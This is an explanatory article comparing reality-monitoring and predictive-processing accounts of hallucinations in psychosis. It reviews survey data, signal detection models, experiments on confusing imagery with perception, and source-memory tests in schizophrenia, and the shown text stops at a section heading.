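# Hallucinations in Psychosis: Reality Monitoring and Predictive Processing Explanations

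## What hallucinations in psychosis are, and the two main explanations

A hallucination is a perception-like experience with no matching external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking or seeing a figure in an empty room. In an illusion, a person misperceives a real object, such as mistaking a coat on a door for a man. Dolcini (2025) points out in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* that the distinction is less clear in the clinic, where the same patient may see absent things at one time and misperceive real things at another. Psychosis involves hallucinations, delusions (false beliefs held firmly against the evidence) or both. It occurs in schizophrenia, a disorder that typically begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, and also in bipolar disorder, severe depression and several other conditions.

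Esquirol, the French psychiatrist who brought the word "hallucination" into psychiatry in the nineteenth century, required "a thorough conviction" of perceiving something, according to *Voluntary control of auditory hallucinations*. By this definition, somebody who hears a voice but knows that nobody is there is not hallucinating. Twentieth-century textbooks kept the requirement, and the psychologists Slade and Bentall later added that the person must be unable to direct or control the experience. Researchers now usually drop the conviction requirement, with good reason, since conviction varies a great deal between people who otherwise report much the same thing.

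### What people report

Voices are the most common kind of hallucination in psychosis. Waters and Fernyhough (2016), in *Hallucinations*, reviewed 43 articles that compared hallucinations in schizophrenia with those in other groups. On average, 75% of people with schizophrenia hear voices and 30% see visions. About 80% of patients find the experience vivid and real, half locate it outside themselves, 60% report hostile content and 78% feel no control over it. Many hear voices that comment on what they are doing or talk about them in the third person.

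Voices vary a lot around these averages, and some of that variety matters for theory. In *Experiences of hearing voices*, Woods, Jones and colleagues (2015) collected answers to open-ended online questions from 153 voice-hearers. Of these, 67 (44%) described voices that were plainly auditory, like hearing someone in the room. Another 14 (9%) described voices with no sound at all, closer to alien thoughts, and 56 (37%) described a mixture or something in between. One respondent wrote of "a silent scream". About a fifth thought "voice" was the wrong word and preferred phrases such as "intuitive knowing". Voices seemed to come from inside about as often as from outside. Most respondents (81%) heard several voices, and 69% described them as characters with an age, a temper or intentions of their own.

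The sample was self-selected and mostly female, and only 38 people reported schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder (schizophrenia-like symptoms together with episodes of mania or depression), so the 44% is not a figure for psychosis. Woods and colleagues did compare those 38 with the other participants and found no significant difference in how auditory, external or commanding the voices were, but a comparison that small could miss a moderate difference.

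Estimates of how common hallucinations are vary by condition and depend considerably on how researchers ask about them. In *Hearing voices and other altered perceptual experiences*, Toh, Richards and colleagues (2025) collected estimates across diagnoses, some of which appear below. They attribute the wide ranges partly to differing definitions and questionnaires.

| Group | Auditory hallucinations | Visual hallucinations |
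|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia spectrum disorders | 64–80% | 23–31% |
| Bipolar disorder | 11–63% | 26% |
| Major depression | 5–40% | 23% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 22–50% | 11–50% |
| Parkinson's disease | 9% | 28% |
| Lewy body disease | 31% | 62% |
| General population | 10–15% | 17% |

Estimates of how many patients hallucinate at a given time are lower. *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum* gives weighted means of 59% for auditory and 27% for visual hallucinations in schizophrenia, over 29 studies. The figures in the general-population row are even less certain. A survey of 52 countries, reported in *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care*, put the prevalence of hallucinations of any kind at 5.8%, with 0.8% in Vietnam and 31.4% in Nepal. Differences that large are probably due in part to what people are willing to call a hallucination.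 Regular, complex voices in people who don't need care are much rarer, at around 1 to 2% according to *Time varying dynamics of hallucinations in clinical and non-clinical voice-hearers*.

Clinicians apparently cannot recognise schizophrenia from the hallucinations alone. Waters and Fernyhough checked whether other groups shared 21 features typical of hallucinations in schizophrenia. Other psychiatric disorders had 20 of them, medical and neurological conditions 18, drug and alcohol conditions 14, and people without any disorder 11. Only onset in the late teens or early twenties was specific to schizophrenia. Distress distinguishes patients from healthy voice-hearers better than the form of the voices does. In the survey by Woods and colleagues, 47% of respondents with a diagnosis associated their voices with fear, compared with 12% of those without one.

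### Content, sense of reality and belief

A man might hear his neighbour threatening him through the wall while the neighbour is away. His experience has sensory content, which includes words, a tone and a direction. It also has a sense of reality, meaning that the voice seems to him to be in the world rather than imagined. Finally, he believes that the neighbour is threatening him. These three usually occur together, so it is easy to explain one and assume that the others follow.

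Perceptual content and the sense of reality can occur separately, though. In derealisation, which can follow acute stress or lack of sleep, people see their surroundings more or less normally, but the surroundings feel unreal. Some philosophers infer that the sense of reality is something more than perceptual content, although Dolcini notes that others dispute this. Conversely, in *Verbal hallucinations, intentionality, and interpersonal experience*, Ratcliffe and Frerejouan (2018) discuss voices that lack some or all auditory qualities. Ratcliffe, a philosopher who has worked with voice-hearers, describes these as a sense of perceiving without the usual perceptual content, and he suspects that most voices are like this. In the survey by Woods and colleagues, 46% of respondents had thought-like or mixed voices, which makes his suspicion plausible but does not settle it. Ratcliffe also grants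 that content contributes to the sense of perceiving, so when the content is missing the sense is partial, and the hearer often notices something odd about the experience.

An experience can feel real to someone who knows it is not. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) give the example of lucid dreams in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*. In clinical use, insight means knowing that a hallucination is not real while having it. A person's insight can be partial and can change over time. People with hallucinations from eye disease usually have insight, whereas people with psychosis more often take their voices as fully real. Reduced insight is uncommon in the general population. *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population*, an online survey of 10,448 participants, reported a rate of 10 to 11%.

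How a person interprets a voice also depends on the ideas available to them. Toh and colleagues describe comparative studies in which voice-hearers in the United States tended to report violent voices and use diagnostic terms, while those in India more often had relationships with voices that gave guidance. A mechanism inside one brain is unlikely to explain that difference by itself, and neither of the two main explanations was designed to.

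### Why imagination and perception need telling apart

Everyone's brain produces sensory signals that nothing outside has caused, such as when people picture a route, replay a conversation or talk silently to themselves. According to *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026), this kind of simulation helps with planning, memory and decisions, but people risk mistaking it for reality.

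People risk mistaking imagery for perception because both use much of the same brain tissue. Picturing an object engages parts of the visual cortex that also respond when one sees it. According to *Defining imagination*, the two differ in the direction and strength of their signals. Perception is driven by input from the eyes and produces strong, specific patterns in the visual cortex, whereas imagery depends on signals from higher brain areas. The location of activity therefore does not show what caused it. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) describe two cues the brain could use to tell imagery from perception. It could keep track of the intention to imagine and discount whatever follows from it, or it could rely on strength, since imagined signals are generally weaker, and treat a signal as real once it passes a reality threshold.

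In an old experiment, the psychologist C. W. Perky projected very dim pictures of objects while people were trying to imagine those objects, and the participants mistook the pictures for their own imagery. A hallucination is the reverse error, but Perky's result suggests that people could also mistake something internal for a real stimulus. People probably don't rely only on how strong an experience is to tell imagery from perception. *Imagery* (2026) points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that images, unlike real things, can often be summoned and moved at will.

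### Signal detection, priors and precision

Research on both explanations often uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person tells a signal from noise (sensitivity) and how readily the person answers "present" (criterion).

Three invented listeners each hear 100 bursts of noise, half of them with a faint word mixed in, and say after every burst whether there was a word. Anna says yes to 40 of the 50 bursts with a word and to 10 of the 50 without. Ben says yes to 45 and 17, and Clara to 33 and 17. Ben and Clara report the same number of absent words, but for different reasons. Ben separates words from noise as well as Anna does (both score about 1.7 on the standard sensitivity scale), but he says yes on weaker evidence, so he detects more real words and also reports more absent ones. Clara, like Anna, has no bias towards yes or no, but she is worse at separating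 words from noise, with a sensitivity of about 0.8.

A "yes" to a burst without a word is a false alarm, and many experiments use false alarms as a laboratory stand-in for hallucinations. It is reasonable to question this use, because the counts alone don't show why someone said "yes". Ben may have heard 17 words that were not there, or he may have heard nothing and tended to say "yes" anyway.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a follow-up to Perky's work in which Segal and Fusella found that people are less sensitive to faint stimuli while they are imagining something, particularly when the imagined and real stimuli belong to the same sense. Imagining a sound seems to interfere with hearing one, roughly as one would expect if both compete for shared machinery.

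Priors and precision come from a different tradition, which treats perception as a kind of inference. A prior is what the brain expects before the sensory evidence arrives. Precision is the inverse of variance, so measurements that cluster tightly are more precise than measurements that scatter. The precision the brain assigns to a prior or a sensory signal is how reliable it takes that source to be. The resulting perception is a compromise between the prior and the sensory signal, weighted towards whichever the brain treats as more reliable. A woman waiting for an important call may hear her phone ring while she is in the shower, even though it is silent, because the water makes the evidence from her ears imprecise and her expectation counts for more. With the water off, she should hear that the phone is silent, even if she expects the call just as strongly.

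### The two explanations

The reality-monitoring explanation holds that a hallucination is made of ordinary mental material whose source the person misjudges. Source monitoring is the ability to judge where a memory, thought or experience came from, and reality monitoring is the part that separates what one generated oneself from what the world caused. Bentall proposed in 1990 that hallucinations result from a failure of reality monitoring, according to the review *Hallucinations* (Kumar, Soren and Chaudhury, 2009). The misjudged material is usually thought to be inner speech, the silent talking that accompanies much thought. If someone attributes her inner speech to an outside source (an externalising error), she hears a voice. This accounts well for voices that seem partly like thoughts and for why voices feel alien. It accounts less well for a voice as loud and textured as that of a person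 in the room, because inner speech does not normally sound like that. *Modality-general and modality-specific processes in hallucinations* (Fernyhough, 2019) raises the further difficulty that a failure of a general monitoring skill does not obviously explain why patients hear voices so much more often than they smell or feel things that are not there. Fernyhough suggests that voices may matter more to people, socially and emotionally, but treats the question as open.

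Predictive processing places the error earlier, when the percept is formed. According to this framework, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the mismatch (the prediction error) to revise its estimate of the world. On this account, hallucinations occur when prior expectations (priors) receive too much weight relative to the sensory evidence, so the brain settles on an estimate that the evidence does not support. The shower example then extends to a quiet room, where a person hears the phone ring because the brain expects it to and the silence fails to correct the expectation. Since ordinary perception also combines expectation and evidence, a hallucinated voice should sound and feel real, and the theory needs no separate act of misattribution. One weakness is that the theory can explain hallucinations with priors that are either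 too strong or too weak. Dolcini cites reviews in which priors in psychosis look too strong in some settings and too weak in others, so the theory needs to specify in advance which to expect.

Reality monitoring assigns a source to a signal that already exists, whereas the weighting of priors shapes the signal itself. In principle, someone could have a fault in either process without the other, or have both, and the effects could add up. Fernyhough thinks a fuller model may combine the candidate processes. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, partly because both can account for a lax criterion in a detection task. The person may be accepting too much as real, or may be expecting words to be there.

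### A clinical hypothesis and a theory of consciousness

"Reality monitoring" also refers to two other ideas that are easily confused with Bentall's. One is a skill that psychologists first studied through memory. In a typical task, participants see some items as pictures and others only as words, and later have to say which were pictures. *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures* (Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues, 2017) used such a task with 26 healthy people. The other idea is the framework behind these tasks, developed by Marcia Johnson and her colleagues. It holds that memories carry no label for their source, so people infer it from cues: much sensory detail suggests perception, and traces of mental effort suggest imagination. The clinical hypothesis is that people who hallucinate make this inference badly, and that the same weakness affects their present experience. Extending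 the weakness from memory to present experience is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

Perceptual reality monitoring is the corresponding judgement about a current sensory signal. Dijkstra and colleagues use the term for an ability, which researchers can study without holding any view about consciousness.

Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) theory, developed in particular by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, holds that a sensory state produces conscious perception when a monitoring mechanism classifies it as a reliable sign of the present world. This monitor sorts sensory signals into external, internally generated and noise. A signal classified as noise produces no conscious perception, however active the visual cortex is. On this theory, a hallucination is the experience a person has when the monitor classifies an internally generated signal or noise as external. The monitor works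 automatically and is distinct from the person's considered judgment, so a patient with insight can see a figure vividly and still know that nobody is there.

The clinical hypothesis could be true and PRM theory false, or the reverse. On nearly any theory of consciousness, a patient who remembers an imagined word as spoken was conscious both when she imagined it and when she recalled it. Her mistake is therefore evidence about how she attributes sources, but almost no evidence about what makes a sensory state conscious.

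## How the brain might tell perception from imagination, and how that could fail

Neurons in sensory areas often fire when the thing they normally respond to is absent. PRM theory starts from this problem, and the philosopher Michel gives three examples in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, at rates as high as those a real face produces. When somebody holds five objects in mind for ten seconds, activity in visual areas still carries information about them after they have gone from view. When somebody expects a picture, the pattern of activity for it can appear before the picture does. In each case, the person should not believe that the thing is present at that moment. Michel concludes that the brain needs a mechanism between perception and belief, so that similar signals can have different consequences.

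### What the monitor receives and what it outputs

The monitor receives only some of the signals from sensory areas. Some are too weak or brief to affect it, and others have no route to it. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye do not connect to it directly. The signals that do arrive may come from the outside world, higher brain areas or random neural noise.

Michel thinks the monitor probably combines several cues to sort these signals. The main one is the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity stands above the usual background level. The monitor must either track that background level or, more plausibly, assume it. Voluntary control is another cue, but it is not enough by itself, because people also change what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability may help too, as images that come to mind involuntarily are mostly less predictable than events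 in the world.

According to Michel, the monitor's output resembles a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of a piece of information rather than a copy of it. If the activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor's output would amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". Other systems can follow the address to find out about the dot, so the monitor does not need to represent redness or roundness.

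If the monitor classifies the activity at 101 as external, the person sees a red dot and feels strongly inclined to believe that one is there. If the monitor classifies it as the brain's own product, the person at most pictures a dot, without that inclination. If the monitor classifies it as noise, the person is not conscious of it, though it may still affect behaviour. Michel describes only two outputs and treats noise as one kind of internal signal. His version leaves unclear why people are conscious of mental images but not of neural noise, which is a reason to prefer the three-way version.

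The excitability of neurons in the visual cortex varies from moment to moment. If the brain's reality monitor is calibrated to a constant background level, it should mistake ordinary noise for a signal whenever excitability is high. When the visual cortex is highly excitable just before a trial, people do give more false alarms in detection tasks, and in discrimination tasks they report clearer experiences and more confidence without being more accurate. Rahnev and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, when injecting noise into the visual cortex lowered accuracy and raised confidence. Michel interprets these false reports as small conscious hallucinations.

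He explains blindsight as the opposite error. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and can respond to objects they say they do not see. The damage lowers sensory activity overall, and a monitor still set to the old noise level would classify the remaining real signals as noise.

Covering both cases with one assumption is attractive, but Michel infers the monitor's estimate of the noise from the behaviour that the estimate is supposed to explain. The theory can therefore accommodate both people who report too much and people who report too little. The participants may also have changed how they answered without any change in what they saw.

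### Why experience and belief can differ

According to Michel, the monitor's output gives people "stubborn dispositions to believe". A woman who sees a red dot may accept a reliable friend's word that there is none, but the dot still looks present and she still feels pulled towards believing in it. Michel compares this with a headache, which nobody can reason away. Somebody who hallucinates with insight would be in the same position.

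An experiment by Mihali and colleagues, which Dijkstra and colleagues describe in their study of confidence, supports the separation. Participants first learned how a visual illusion worked. They then reported what they saw in some blocks of trials and what they believed was on the screen in others. They took the illusion into account only when reporting what they believed.

PRM theory does not explain why one person resists the pull towards belief and another gives in. A patient's certainty that his neighbour is threatening him through the wall needs some further explanation, perhaps in how he weighs other evidence. As Michel acknowledges, the theory also leaves open why an experience has its particular character. It might explain why a voice is conscious and seems real, but explaining the voice's gruffness or accent requires looking at the sensory activity itself. The pointer idea could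 be extended, speculatively, to the soundless voices that some people report, since the monitor could in principle mark an address as "the world right now" even if the address held very little auditory detail.

### Gershman's adversarial account

PRM theorists often call the monitor the discriminator, a term from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one program (the generator) produces artificial images, and another (the discriminator) receives a mixture of real and artificial images and estimates which are real. The two are trained together, the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to get more of its images classified as real.

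The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman proposed in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* that the brain learns in a similar way. If so, the brain needs to tell reality from imagination to learn and interpret its input, as well as to avoid mistakes. Hallucinations could occur because the discriminator accepts too many of the generator's products, or because the generator produces something so realistic that even a good discriminator accepts it. A lax discriminator should also make the person's internally generated content less faithful to the world over months or years, because the generator improves only while the discriminator rejects its poor products. PRM theory does not predict this slower effect.

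The analogy has limits. In theory, training ends when the artificial images match the real ones and the discriminator does no better than chance, whereas most people can easily tell a remembered kitchen from the one they are standing in. A computer program can also correct the discriminator using a record of which images were real. The brain has no such record, so it would need some other clue to what was real.

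### Adding imagined and external signals

The simplest cue a monitor could use is signal strength, and the anatomy of the visual system gives this idea some support. Input from the eyes enters the middle layers of the primary visual cortex and makes neurons there fire. Signals from higher areas arrive in other layers, where they mostly adjust firing that is already under way. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, add that imagined signals are less precise. Neurons in higher areas respond to large regions of the visual field, which limits how sharp an image that starts there can be. The same review also gives reasons why strength cannot be the only cue. People with hyperphantasia, who have extremely vivid imagery, still know that they are imagining, and people usually take a faint real object to be real.

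Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models of how imagined and external signals combine. In the formulas below, X is the strength of the external signal, V is the strength of the imagined one, and α scales the external signal. X and V vary randomly from trial to trial. In every model, the brain judges something real if the quantity in the middle column exceeds the reality threshold.

| Model | Compared with the threshold | Prediction when people imagine the same thing that is shown |
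|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | X | Imagery has no effect on "real" judgements |
| Suppression | αX − V | Fewer "real" judgements, and more vivid imagery when people judge the stimulus imagined |
| Source mixing | V + αX | More "real" judgements, and more vivid imagery when people judge the stimulus real |

The source-mixing model makes the odder prediction about vividness because it adds imagery and perception together into one experience. If a person pictures a striped patch while a faint one is on the screen, and the combined experience is strong, the model predicts that she will say both that her imagery was vivid and that the patch was real.

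An invented example shows what the model implies for hallucinations. A woman sometimes pictures a figure at the end of a dim corridor. Her imagery has a mean strength of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and her reality threshold is 2.5, so the imagined figure crosses the threshold about 7% of the time. A real but poorly lit figure has a strength of 3, and she judges it real 69% of the time when she is not imagining anything. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

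| | Imagined figure judged real | Faint real figure judged real | Empty corridor judged to hold a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 7% | 69% | 0.6% |
| Imagery of strength 2 | 31% | 69% | 0.6% |
| Threshold of 1.5 | 31% | 93% | 7% |
| Noise of 1.5 | 16% | 63% | 5% |

Stronger imagery makes her mistake imagination for reality as often as a lower threshold does, so counting those mistakes is not enough to tell which has changed. Only the lower threshold also makes her more likely to notice real figures and to report a figure in an empty corridor. In signal detection terms, the lower threshold is a change of criterion, whereas stronger imagery reduces her sensitivity to the difference between imagined and real figures, because their mean strengths are now 1 apart instead of 2. If noise increases and she does not adjust for it, she makes more false reports and notices real figures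 slightly less often.

The comparison only works if she is not picturing the figure when the real one appears. If she is, the two signals add up to 4 with her original imagery, and she judges the figure real 93% of the time. With the stronger imagery they add up to 5, and she judges it real 99% of the time. An experimenter who did not control what she was imagining could easily mistake strong imagery for a low threshold.

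### The Perky effect

Perky's participants took dim projected pictures for their own imagery, which seems to contradict the source-mixing model. If the picture and the mental image had added up, more people should have noticed that something was there. Dijkstra and Fleming offer several explanations. The result may have been a false positive from a small sample. People in 1910 may have had a higher reality threshold for pictures on a wall, since they had little reason to suspect a hidden projector. The participants may also have experienced the pictures as real but reasoned that they must be imaginary. One of them remarked that "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

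The false-positive explanation is hard to maintain, because other laboratories have found that imagery interferes with perception. Adam Reeves reviews this work in *Imagery*. Among Segal and Fusella's 14 participants, visual imagery lowered sensitivity to faint pictures from 2.74 to 1.70, and auditory imagery lowered sensitivity to faint sounds from 2.72 to 1.78, while the criterion for reporting a stimulus hardly changed. In later experiments, the interference lasted four to five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds, and it disappeared when they imagined the object behind the target, so distraction is an unlikely cause.

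Reeves also found that imagery helps when the task is hard enough. He asked 54 students to report the position of a briefly shown line, either while picturing an everyday object or without imagery. Imagery improved the performance of students whose sensitivity without imagery was below about 0.7 and worsened it for those above. This crossover point was the same whether the images were vivid or weak, moving or still.

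His explanation is that imagery strengthens the signal but also adds noise that grows with the signal. Sensitivity with imagery is then aS/√(b²S² + 1), where S is the sensitivity without imagery, a is the boost to the signal and b is the size of the added noise. Values of about a = 4 and b = 5 fit his students best. With these values, a student with an unaided sensitivity of 0.1 would improve to about 0.36, and one at 1.65 would drop to about 0.79.

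Reported Perky effects have shrunk over the decades. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people's thresholds have fallen as projected and recorded images became common. Reeves attributes the decline to a change in method, noting that Segal kept unaided accuracy at around 90%, while recent studies keep it at around 71% or lower, close to the point where imagery stops impairing performance and starts improving it. Reeves's explanation seems better supported, since the best-performing participants still show a full-sized Perky effect.

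Reeves also disputes the claim by Dijkstra and colleagues that imagery adds sensory evidence. In one of their earlier experiments, participants looked for faint striped patches (gratings) in visual noise. When Reeves converted the results to sensitivity, five of the six values with imagery were lower than without it. But imagining the matching patch raised false alarms from 4.2% to 8.0%, and detections at a low contrast from 21.8% to 34.5%. The source-mixing model predicts this, because adding the same amount to every trial, with or without a patch, produces more "yes" answers and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Reeves's calculation therefore counts against the idea that imagery makes people better at seeing faint things, but is less of a problem for the idea that people take imagery as evidence.

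### Testing the source-mixing model

Participants who know that real pictures may appear start looking for them, so Dijkstra and Fleming gave each person only one critical trial. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272, excluding those who could not see the stimuli well enough or did not follow the instructions. On each of ten trials, participants looked at moving visual noise, imagined a grating tilted to the left or right, and rated its vividness from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was just visible. Its tilt either matched the imagined one or was at right angles to it. The researchers then asked whether a grating had really been on the screen.

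Among people whose imagery matched the grating, 41% said the grating was real, compared with 25% of those whose imagery did not match. In the matching group, those who said "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than those who said "imagined" (2.16). Of the three models, only source mixing predicts both results.

The gap between 41% and 25% in the first comparison may be partly due to Dijkstra and Fleming excluding 36 people who reported a real grating with the wrong tilt. Somebody who imagined a left tilt, saw a right tilt and took the imagined grating for real would have given this answer. In the matching group, the same confusion would have counted as a correct "real" judgement.

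The second experiment avoids this problem because no grating appeared at all. Of the 339 participants in the final sample, 40 (about 12%) said that one had. They rated the vividness of their imagery on that trial at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.29 among those who correctly said they had imagined the grating. They also reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials. This is the clearest evidence in the study that healthy people sometimes mistake imagery for perception, although the 12% error rate came from a task in which participants were trying hard to see something in noise.

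Dijkstra and Fleming then reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated either how vivid their mental images were or how visible briefly shown pictures were. Both ratings tracked activity in the same three areas towards the front of the brain, including the anterior insula. A program trained to tell vivid from weak imagery was also reliably but only slightly better than chance at telling clear from unclear perception, with an accuracy of 52 to 53% (chance is 50%).

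In a later study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity during the reality judgement itself. They used functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Participants looked for one pattern while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Scientific American reported that those who imagined the pattern they were looking for were more likely to say they had seen it, even when it was absent. They also rated their imagery as more vivid when a matching pattern was on the screen, as the source-mixing model predicts.

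The researchers traced these judgements to the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that processes complex visual features. Activity there reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and its trial-to-trial changes predicted when participants would confuse the two. The region also interacted with a network of frontal areas whose activity reflected the final yes-or-no judgement. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret this as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus, which is roughly what PRM theory requires. Lau is the theory's main author, so his reading is not neutral. Functional MRI is also slow, which makes it hard to rule out that participants decided a pattern was there and then attended to it more, raising activity in the fusiform gyrus.

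### Do people notice that they are confusing the two?

People might say "yes" more often when they are imagining the thing they are looking for, and still know that those answers are less trustworthy. Dijkstra and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 102 and 111 participants. In separate blocks, participants looked for a grating while imagining the same grating, imagining one perpendicular to it, or imagining nothing. They rated their confidence on a slider after each answer. Imagining the same grating made people say "present" more readily, lowering their criterion from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, but it did not change their sensitivity. Imagining the perpendicular grating made them slightly less sensitive.

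If participants had known about this effect, they should have been less confident in "present" answers while imagining the grating, and more confident in "absent" answers. Instead, their confidence did not change reliably in the first experiment, and in the second they were slightly more confident in their "present" answers. The researchers call these conventional tests inconclusive and rely more on a model that estimates how strong the evidence must be before a person feels confident. In their simulation, full insight put the "present" cutoff about 0.4 further from the decision criterion than the "absent" cutoff. The estimated gap was close to zero in both experiments, with an upper limit of 0.22 in the first, which rules out full insight but not slight insight.

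Afterwards, however, many participants could describe the effect. In the second experiment, participants rated how imagining the same grating had affected their answers, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant much more likely to say "present", and the average was 68. These ratings were unrelated to how much imagery had actually changed each person's answers, so participants may have been reporting a general idea of what imagination does. People who know that their mind can mislead them may still be unable to tell when it is happening, which would make insight during a hallucination difficult.

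The study also bears on whether imagery makes a person say "present" more often because she sees more or because she becomes less strict about what counts. If she were only less strict, she might be expected to give the extra "present" answers with low confidence. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that imagery changes perception itself, but the conventional tests are so unclear that the evidence is moderate at best. The question of whether there was a grating on the screen is also ambiguous, because participants could answer it based on what they saw or what they believed.

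### A faulty monitor or an unusual signal

Dijkstra and Fleming describe two ways the source-mixing model could produce hallucinations. Internally generated activity could be strong enough to cross a normal threshold, or the brain could set the threshold badly. Dijkstra has since suggested corresponding faults in specific brain areas. In people with visual hallucinations, the fusiform gyrus may be too active during imagery, or the anterior insula may not monitor its signals correctly. If the activity is too strong, the monitor works normally and applies its usual standard to a signal as strong as a real perception.

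Even a sound monitor may be unable to avoid the error. In the corridor example, the best threshold for telling imagery of strength 1 from a real figure of strength 3 is 2, which gives 16% errors in each direction. With imagery of strength 2, the best threshold is 2.5, and the errors rise to 31%. Dijkstra and Fleming make the general point that vivid imagery makes it harder to find any threshold that cleanly separates imagery from perception.

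Some evidence supports the idea that unusually strong imagery signals cause hallucinations. The review by Dijkstra and colleagues cites a study in which people with schizophrenia had more vivid visual imagery than others, and the 2023 experiments linked vivid imagery to reality errors in healthy people. But people with hyperphantasia rarely mistake their images for reality, and Reeves notes that vivid imagers show slightly smaller Perky effects than people with moderate imagery. Vividness ratings may be a poor measure of signal strength. A better test would present faint real stimuli to people who hallucinate, at moments when they are imagining nothing. A low threshold should make them detect more of these stimuli and report more that are absent, while strong imagery should affect neither. Even a clear result would not show that the monitor is at fault, though, because a strong expectation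 could produce much the same results as a low threshold.

The neurologist Adam Zeman has objected that there is a big step from misjudging a small fluctuation in sensory experience to seeing a fully formed hallucination and remaining convinced of it for some time. This is a serious objection because the participants in these experiments were deliberately imagining a simple pattern in noise for a few seconds. Someone with psychosis may hear several characters speak in sentences over many years, without trying to imagine anything. The experiments show that healthy people sometimes take internal signals as evidence about the world, but they do not explain where a voice's sentences come from or why the error persists.

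Nearly all of these experiments also concern vision. Dijkstra and Fleming point out that one's own speech produces a signal about as strong as someone else's, so it is useful for the brain to dampen the sensory effects of speaking. Visual imagery is usually weak and may not need dampening. They also cite evidence that visual and auditory hallucinations depend on partly different mechanisms. A threshold on signal strength may therefore explain visual hallucinations better than hearing voices, even though hearing voices is more common in psychosis.

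## Memory tests of reality monitoring in people with schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia make more mistakes than other people about where their memories came from. The evidence that such mistakes contribute to hallucinations comes mostly from tests in which participants produce some words, hear or read others, and later say which were which. Bentall's hypothesis predicts that patients who hallucinate will make more externalising errors in particular, mistaking their own words for someone else's, than patients who do not hallucinate.

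### How people infer the source of a memory

These tests rest on Johnson's source monitoring framework, in which people infer where a memory came from. *Monitoring what is real* lists sensory detail, traces of mental effort, time and place, meaning and emotion as cues. For example, somebody who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that she heard it on the radio. To separate real from imagined events, people may add up these cues, weighting some more than others, or compare the memory with earlier ones of a similar kind.

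Simons, Garrison and Johnson add in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring* that people also reason about their memories. They look for facts that support or contradict a memory, and their beliefs and motives can sway them. For example, a woman may be unsure whether she told her sister about a job offer or only planned to. If she remembers her sister's surprised voice, she will probably decide that she told her. If she mostly remembers working out how to phrase the news, she may decide that she only planned to. If she then recalls that her sister was abroad that week, she may conclude that she never told her, however vivid the memory is.

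A person could externalise an imagined conversation, remembering it as real, for several reasons. They could have imagined it with as much sensory detail as a real one, or with so little effort that nothing marks it as their own. They could also accept too little evidence that something happened. Simons and colleagues point out that errors can arise when a person stores an event, when features of other memories later mix with it, or when the person retrieves it.

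Healthy people externalise too, more often with sounds than with pictures. Simons and colleagues suggest that inner speech may resemble real speech more closely than mental images resemble what we see. If so, this would help explain why voices are the most common hallucination in psychosis, but not why most people with inner speech never hear voices.

### One test, from study phase to score

Reality monitoring is one kind of source monitoring. Researchers also test whether people can tell two internal sources apart, such as words they said aloud and words they said silently, or two external ones, such as words on the left and right of a screen. A patient who does badly on all of these tests probably has general difficulty remembering sources.

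Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, used a typical reality-monitoring test built from familiar word pairs. In the study phase, participants saw some pairs complete ("bacon and eggs"). For others, they saw only the first letter of the second word and had to supply the rest. Either the participant or the experimenter then read the pair aloud. Participants had to remember both whether the second word had been shown in full and who had read the pair aloud. In the test phase, they saw either the first word of a studied pair or a new word, and had four seconds to answer. The choices were "seen", "imagined" and "new" in one set of trials, and "self", "researcher" and "new" in the other. Each of the six blocks had 24 studied pairs and 12 new words.

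As an example of the scoring, an invented participant, David, studies 40 complete and 40 incomplete pairs and then sees 20 new words among the old ones.

| | Answers "seen" | Answers "imagined" | Answers "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 complete pairs | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 incomplete pairs | 9 | 28 | 3 |
| 20 new words | 1 | 1 | 18 |

David recognises 73 of the 80 old items (91%) and wrongly calls 2 of the 20 new words old (10%), so his recognition score is 81%. He gives the right source for 60 of the 73 items he recognises, so his reality-monitoring accuracy is 82%. Garrison and colleagues measured externalising as a share of mistakes. David makes 12 mistakes on incomplete pairs and says he saw the word in 9 of them, so his externalising score is 75%. He makes 8 mistakes on complete pairs and answers "imagined" in 4 of them, so his internalising score is 50%.

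Separating these scores matters because somebody who forgets a lot will get sources wrong even without any particular trouble with reality monitoring. But a share of mistakes doesn't reflect how many mistakes there were. Another participant who wrongly answered "seen" three times and "new" once would also score 75%. The score can't be calculated for people who make no mistakes in a condition, so Garrison and colleagues excluded 8 of their 47 participants from this analysis for the seen-or-imagined trials and 15 for the who-spoke trials.

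### Bentall's experiment

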